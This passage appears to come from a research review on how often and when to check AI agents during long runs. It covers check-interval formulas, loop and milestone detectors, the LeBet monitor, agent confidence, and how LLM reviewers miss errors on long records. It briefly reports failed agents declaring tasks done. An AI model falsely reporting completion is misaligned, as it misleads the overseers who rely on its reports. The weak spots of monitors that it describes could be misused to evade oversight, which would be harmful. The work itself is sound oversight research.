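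If the costs of checks and errors are unknown, the supervisor can schedule the next check by limiting the risk of an error before it. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) schedules each inspection so that the probability of a failure before it stays below a limit Q. The railway study also uses an acceptable failure probability, because it had no cost data. With Q at 30%, the next check would come 10 steps after a passed check but fewer than 4 steps after a failed one. As with Munford and Shahani's equal-risk rule, the interval changes more with the error rate than it does under the square-root rule.

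### An error rate that jumps during the run

The same method works if the error rate can change. Suppose it starts at 1% and, before each step, has a 1% chance of jumping to 10% for the rest of the run, and that rollback doesn't undo the jump. Averaged over all runs, the error rate at step 100 is 6.7%, and a schedule fixed in advance would have to check much more often late in the run.

In a run that has passed every check, however, the estimated error rate never rises above about 2%, because an agent with the higher rate would probably have failed a check by then. If a ten-step segment then fails, the estimate rises to 6.2%, and the interval between checks should shrink to 57% of its previous length. If the checks are reliable enough to show which runs have deteriorated, a rising average error rate does not by itself justify more frequent late checks in every run.

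### Loops, tool errors and milestones

Signals that appear between checks can bring the next check forward, and loops are among the easiest to detect. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, failed runs by two small agents were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as their successful ones and had far more repeated actions. The paper's system uses two small text classifiers to decide when a larger model should step in. One reads the last few steps and hands control to the larger model if the agent seems stuck. The other recognises when the agent has completed a milestone and triggers the larger model to verify the work since the last verified milestone.

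The first classifier found 92.0% of the stretches where the agent was stuck, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct. The milestone classifier found 64.9% of milestones, and 59.4% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure agreement with labels from a language model, and the researchers discarded cases where repeated labels disagreed, so the classifiers would probably do worse on unclear cases.

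Loop detection doesn't help if the agent works steadily towards the wrong goal. Many failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done, which suggests it had drifted without getting stuck. Milestone checks are meant to catch this kind of drift. The two classifiers together worked better than either alone.

Yu and colleagues let the reviewer set the next interval. After each review, a language model gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

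L = Lₘᵢₙ + (1 − ρ)(Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

steps. The default limits are 4 and 8 steps, so an urgent run gets reviews at most twice as often as a calm one. The agent can also request a review itself.

In robotics, *CheckVLA* (2026) replanned in response to a trigger instead of at regular intervals, with almost the same number of model calls. The table compares fixed and triggered timing in the three studies.

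| Source | Test | Fixed intervals | Triggered or adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* | OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 55.1% at $0.07 per task | 58.2% at $0.05 |
| *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* | WebArena (web tasks) | 52.5% at $0.24 per task | 58.8% at $0.21 |
| Yu and colleagues | ScienceWorld, scheduled reviews only | 74.5% with 6.1 reviews | 72.3% with 6.1 reviews |
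| Yu and colleagues | ScienceWorld, with agent requests | 69.0% with 7.8 reviews | 76.8% with 7.1 reviews |
| *CheckVLA* | Mobile robot tasks | 27.6% with 10.1 calls | 31.5% with 10.0 calls |

Triggers did better in four of the five comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The difference on OSWorld is about 11 of 359 tasks and could be due to chance. The WebArena result is more convincing. Its runs last only about ten steps, and the researchers think a check every 3, 5 or 7 steps often came too early or too late. But their system also hands control to the larger model whenever the agent gets stuck, so its advantage may come partly from the handover rather than the timing. *CheckVLA* isolates the effect of timing better, but it tested robots, which differ greatly from agents that write code or browse the web.

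On ScienceWorld, adaptive intervals helped when the agent could request reviews and did slightly worse when it couldn't. When reviews happened only at the agent's request, the success rate was 73.4%, about the same as with scheduled reviews, and there were far fewer reviews (3.7 per task).

### Adding up weak evidence

A single tool error is weak evidence that a run will fail, since successful agents also make them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, built a monitor called LeBet that accumulates such evidence over many steps. It uses seven rules learned from 180 coding runs, which cover repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing activity. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, then grows at each step where any rule applies and shrinks at each step where none does. It stops the run when the score reaches 100.

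With the published settings, the score is multiplied by 1.066 at each step where a rule matches and by 0.768 at each step where none does (calculated from the paper's formula). Even if a rule matched at every step, the alarm couldn't come before step 73, and one step without a match cancels the growth from about four matching steps. An alarm this slow suits runs of several hundred steps but would be useless in most of the shorter runs that other studies describe.

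On 120 further runs by Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, LeBet stopped 29.6% of the runs that would have failed and 13.6% of those that would have succeeded. It saved 34.5% of the tokens. An alarm multiplied the odds of failure by only 2.2, compared with 6.8 for a failed check in the example above. The test included only 22 successful runs, and LeBet stopped three of them, so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain and the difference between the two stopping rates could be due to chance.

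False alarms would matter less if they triggered a check instead of ending the run. The three successful runs would then have continued after a short delay. When an alarm leads to an intervention, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot to find out whether the intervention rescues more runs than it ruins.

Their data also show that a monitor can be a good alarm but give probabilities too inaccurate for calculating intervals. For runs by GLM-4.7, their monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one 97% of the time, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 36 percentage points. Recalibration reduced the average difference to 15 points. Ranking is enough to decide which of two runs to check first, but calculating an interval requires an actual error rate.

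### Context length, departures from the plan and stated uncertainty

Context length is easy to measure, but it mostly grows with the step number, so a schedule based on it differs little from a fixed one. Context length adds information when an agent reads a very large file early, or when context renewal shortens the context late in a run. A supervisor would still need to know how much the error rate rises with context length for that model and kind of work.

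A departure from the plan is more informative but harder to recognise early. In Lee's analysis of office and technical tasks, the tools agents used in failed runs didn't differ detectably from those in successful runs until three quarters of the way through. A missed milestone may give an earlier warning, though it could also mean the plan was too optimistic.

The agent's own confidence appears to be a poor guide during the run. Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, 2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of web research and expert-level question tasks. They measured how often a failed run had a worse score than a successful one, with 50% being chance. At the end of the run, the average was 85%. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 60%, and at 90% of the way, all were still below 70%. Combining the measures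 didn't help.

The likely reason is that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 86.8% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5. Low confidence in a search that the agent soon abandons is a weak predictor of whether the final answer is right. Confidence became more informative after the last change. Li and colleagues got better results by retrying runs that ended with low confidence than by intervening mid-run.

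Testing whether confidence predicts the final outcome doesn't fully settle the question for scheduling, because a supervisor wants to know whether the current work contains an error. An agent could correctly report low confidence in a bad search and then recover. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which evaluated 14 uncertainty measures for steering agents, also warns that accurate failure prediction doesn't by itself make intervention effective.

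### Reviewers on long records

The reviewer may deteriorate even if the agent doesn't. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as reviewers of 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Human experts had labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and two experts agreed on 89.1% of them. Every step that depended on an earlier error also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it.

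The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. The researchers examined two models' mistakes in detail, and both models approved too many steps, like the lenient reviewer in the earlier table.

On the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.49 percentage points, depending on the reviewer, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.79 to 21.67 points. Larger models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Gemini's accuracy fell a lot with thinking turned off but stayed relatively stable with it on.

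Length may not explain the whole decline. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets, so the longest quarter of runs probably contained more errors, and a lenient reviewer does worst on runs that contain errors. The runs were also short by current standards, averaging 8.5 steps. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a run of fewer than eight steps could fall in the longest quarter. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could give reviewers the same segment with and without a long record of correct work before it.

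The labels also give a good reason to check soon after the user makes a new request, at whatever step it arrives. In τ²-Bench, which simulates conversations with users, first errors tended to come late, often because the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new requirement from the user.

### Shorter segments for a weaker reviewer

If reviewers miss more errors in longer segments, shorter segments are better even when the agent's error rate is constant. Suppose that the share of errors a reviewer misses grows by g with each step in the segment, and that a missed error costs D steps more than one the reviewer catches. With b as the agent's error rate and c as the cost of a check, the work per step that depends on the interval k is about

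c/k + bk + bgkD

The best interval is then

k = √(c/(b(1 + gD)))

If a check takes four steps and the error rate is 1%, the interval without this effect is 20 steps. If the reviewer misses one more error in a hundred for each step added to the interval, and each missed error adds 100 steps, the interval falls to 14. These values of g and D are invented. If the reviewer missed the same share of errors whatever the interval, the total loss would rise, but the formula would give the same interval.

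Shorter segments help only if the reviewer reads less at each check. If it has to read the whole run every time, the amount it reads keeps growing no matter how often it checks. The supervisor could instead give the reviewer the new segment, the original instructions and a short account of the verified work. The reviewer might then miss a conflict with an earlier decision that the account leaves out, so an occasional review of the full record is still useful.

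### When more checks add little

Additional checks are valuable if each one has an independent chance of finding an error. If a reviewer misses half of the remaining errors at each check, 25% of the original errors remain after two checks and 12.5% after three. But suppose the reviewer can never recognise 40% of the errors and catches five sixths of the others at each check. The first check still misses half, but 42% remain after the second and 40% after the third. The second check finds about 8 of every 100 original errors, instead of 25.

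*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports small gains of this kind. A plain model reviewer at the end of each attempt raised an agent's success on OSWorld from 21.7% to 23.4%, and reviews every five steps raised it to 24.3%. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of visual web tasks, success rose from 45.0% to 46.1% with reviews at the end and to 46.9% with reviews every five steps. A better review method improved results substantially under either schedule.

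Frequent checks by a weak reviewer also produce more false alarms. If the reviewer rejects sound work 10% of the time, independently at each check, an agent that makes no mistakes has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks and an 88% chance in twenty. *Opera* (2026), a system that reviews coding agents while they work, filters out some of the reviewers' proposed comments. Weaker reviewers depended more on these filters, mainly because a model reviewing its own work kept raising new issues instead of following up on the one already open. In nearly all settings, fewer than a third of reviews led to a proposed comment.

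A supervisor can find out whether more checks would help by planting known errors in finished segments and having the reviewer examine each segment several times. If the reviewer keeps missing the same errors, a different kind of check, such as running the code or comparing the result with an outside source, would help more than another review.
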